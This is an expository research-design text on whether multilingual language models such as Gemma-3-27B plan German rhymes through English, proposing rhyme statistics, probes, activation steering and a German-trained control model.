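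If a model rarely misses a rhyme, its successful rhymes could also help show whether it plans in English. A model that starts from English rhymes and replaces those that fail in German can keep *Haus* and *Maus*, which also rhyme as *house* and *mouse*. Pairs that rhyme in both languages should then be more common in its verse than in human verse. If they made up 15% of 500 rhymes by the model and 10% of 500 by human poets, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But many short, everyday words are cognates, so a model that prefers simple words could show the same surplus.

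Even a clear surplus could come from translated songs in the training text, so the remaining steps look for English inside the model.

### Probing for English sounds

A small model may not plan its rhymes at all, in which case finding no English plan would not be evidence about its working language. Gemma-3-27B is a good open model to start with, because its activations at the line break clearly affect its rhymes in English. Ma and Rui confirmed this by steering the model. When they added a direction for a new rhyme at the line break, at any one layer from roughly 30 to 40, the model used that rhyme in about 85 to 95% of couplets.

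Researchers would first need to check that Gemma-3-27B behaves the same way in German. They could use pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as *Leid* and *Schmerz* (sorrow and pain), and copy the vector at the line break from one run to the other. If the rhyme doesn't change, the model probably doesn't store the German rhyme at the line break, and it would be better to test the vector at the last word.

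They would then train probes on the vectors at both positions, one set for German rhyme families and another for English ones. An English probe could learn that *Nacht* belongs with *-ight* just by recognising the word, so the researchers should test it on words it hasn't seen. They could train it on lines ending in *Flug*, *Kampf*, *Biss* and *höflich* (flight, fight, bite and polite), along with words from other families, and test it on lines ending in *Nacht*. Those four German words don't rhyme with each other or with *Nacht*, and have little meaning in common. If the probe still assigned *Nacht* to the right English family, the vector would probably contain information about the sound of *night*. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the test would need many words from many families.

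Such information at the last word could be a by-product of reading *Nacht*. At the line break, it would be more likely to concern the next line, especially if it also predicted which word the model went on to write. Finding it there still wouldn't show that the model used it.

A probe for English might also do better only because the model represents English sounds more precisely than those of other languages. The logit lens isn't suitable here because it would add a bias towards English words. The researchers could compare English with French, in which *nuit*, *pluie* and *bruit* rhyme. They could train a probe on German words including *Regen* (rain, *pluie*) and *Lärm* (noise, *bruit*), then test it on *Nacht* (night, *nuit*). If they could detect French rhyme families in German lines as easily as English ones, the model might simply associate each word with its equivalents in several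 languages.

The tokenizer can also distort the comparison. If it splits *Schlacht* (battle) into *Schl* and *acht*, a probe can read the German rhyme directly from the last token, while the model needs a few layers to assemble the word's meaning. The German family would then look easier to detect than the English one for reasons unrelated to planning. Using only single-token words avoids this but leaves fewer words to test.

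### Steering towards an English rhyme

The English *-ight* rhymes suit an intervention well because German has words that sound nearly the same but mean something else. *Leid* (sorrow) sounds almost exactly like *light*, and *Zeit* (time) and *weit* (far) rhyme with it. *Licht* and *Nacht*, the German translations of *light* and *night*, sound quite different. The last word of a steered line can therefore show whether the model has carried over an English sound or translated an English word.

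Researchers could adapt the steering method of Maar and colleagues by computing the direction towards *-ight* from English first lines and adding it to a German first line. Liu and colleagues found that directions for figurative language carried over from other languages in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and output language they tested. It is unknown whether directions for rhyme also carry over.

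Suppose the German line ends in *Baum* (tree), which is often rhymed with *Traum* (dream). If the next line still ends in *Traum*, the steering has had no visible effect. An ending in *Zeit* or *Leid*, which rhyme with English *light*, would mean that the model applied the English sound to German words. An ending in *Licht* (light) or *Nacht* (night) would suggest that it chose an English rhyme word and translated it. An ending in the English word *light* would mean that the steering had changed the output language.

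However, an average over lines that end in *light* and *night* also contains the meanings of those words, which could lead the model to write *Licht* even if the rhyme plays no part. The researchers should therefore compute the direction from lines ending in words like *flight*, *fight*, *bite* and *polite*, and count only translations of other *-ight* words. They should also avoid first lines about evenings or stars, because such lines make *Nacht* and *Licht* likely anyway.

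If the English direction has no effect, the intervention may have been too weak. Steering with a direction computed from German lines ending in *-eit* would test whether steering can change the model's German rhymes at all. The strength also needs to be chosen carefully, because Jacopin found that directions computed in the same way had a length of 4 in a small Llama model and 116 in Gemma-2-2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 gives interventions of very different strengths.

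Jacopin also included checks that would be useful here. Copying a vector onto its own position should change nothing, and it changed nothing in any of 42 runs. Copying one from a poem with the same rhyme should not change the rhyme, and it caused no significant change. Researchers testing German could also add a random direction of the same length, which shouldn't make *Licht* or *Zeit* more common. They should decide in advance which endings count as translations, because after seeing the poem it is easy to find an English word that fits.

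### Predicted results

The four hypotheses about how a model works between languages predict different results, assuming that the model is large enough to plan:

| Hypothesis | Failed German rhymes | Probes at the line break | Steering towards *-ight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | more English-only pairs than the baseline | the English rhyme family is detectable, and more clearly than the French one | more endings like *Licht* and *Nacht* |
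| English-biased concept space | no surplus, unless English sound comes with the concept | mainly the German family, even if meanings lie closer to English words | *Zeit* and *Leid* if the languages share sounds internally, otherwise little change |
| Language-neutral concept space | no surplus | the German family, with no advantage for English over French | *Zeit* and *Leid*, or little change, with no advantage for English directions over French ones |
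| Largely separate processing | no surplus | only the German family | little change, or broken lines |

The test is best at distinguishing an English pivot from the other three possibilities. It can't separate the two kinds of concept space well, and if a concept did come with its English sound, the results would look much like those of a pivot.

The steps may also give conflicting results. If there were a surplus of English-only pairs but steering had no effect, that would point to translated songs or cognates as the cause. If steering produced *Licht* and *Nacht* but ordinary poems had no surplus, the model might be starting from English rhymes and correcting them before it writes the line. Or the steering might have imposed an English plan that the model wouldn't normally form. The probe results from unsteered poems would help distinguish these two explanations.

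### A model trained mostly on German

A useful control would be a model trained mostly on German, with the same size, architecture and total amount of text as one trained mostly on English. If models plan in English because they were trained mostly on English, the German-trained model's German verse should not have the surplus of pairs that rhyme only in English. Its English verse should contain more pairs that rhyme only in German, such as *heart* and *pain* (*Herz* and *Schmerz*).

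Cognates can't easily explain such a reversal, because English and German vocabulary are related in the same way whatever the model was trained on. If the German-trained model showed the same surplus of English-only pairs as the other model, cognates or translated text would explain it better than an English plan. To limit the influence of translated text, the German-trained model's developers would have to remove as much translated verse as they could from its training data.

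The German-trained model would probably also rhyme better in German because its training data included more German poems. The comparison should therefore use the share of failed pairs that rhyme in English, not the number of failures. The tokenizer should give both languages similar numbers of whole-word tokens, or differences in how the models split words could affect the results.

Training such a model at a size that can plan rhymes would be expensive. It would be cheaper to continue training Gemma-3-27B on German, much as Swallow was made by training Llama-2 further on Japanese. If the surplus fell, this would support the idea that the training mix matters. If it didn't, the English habits might have survived from the original training.
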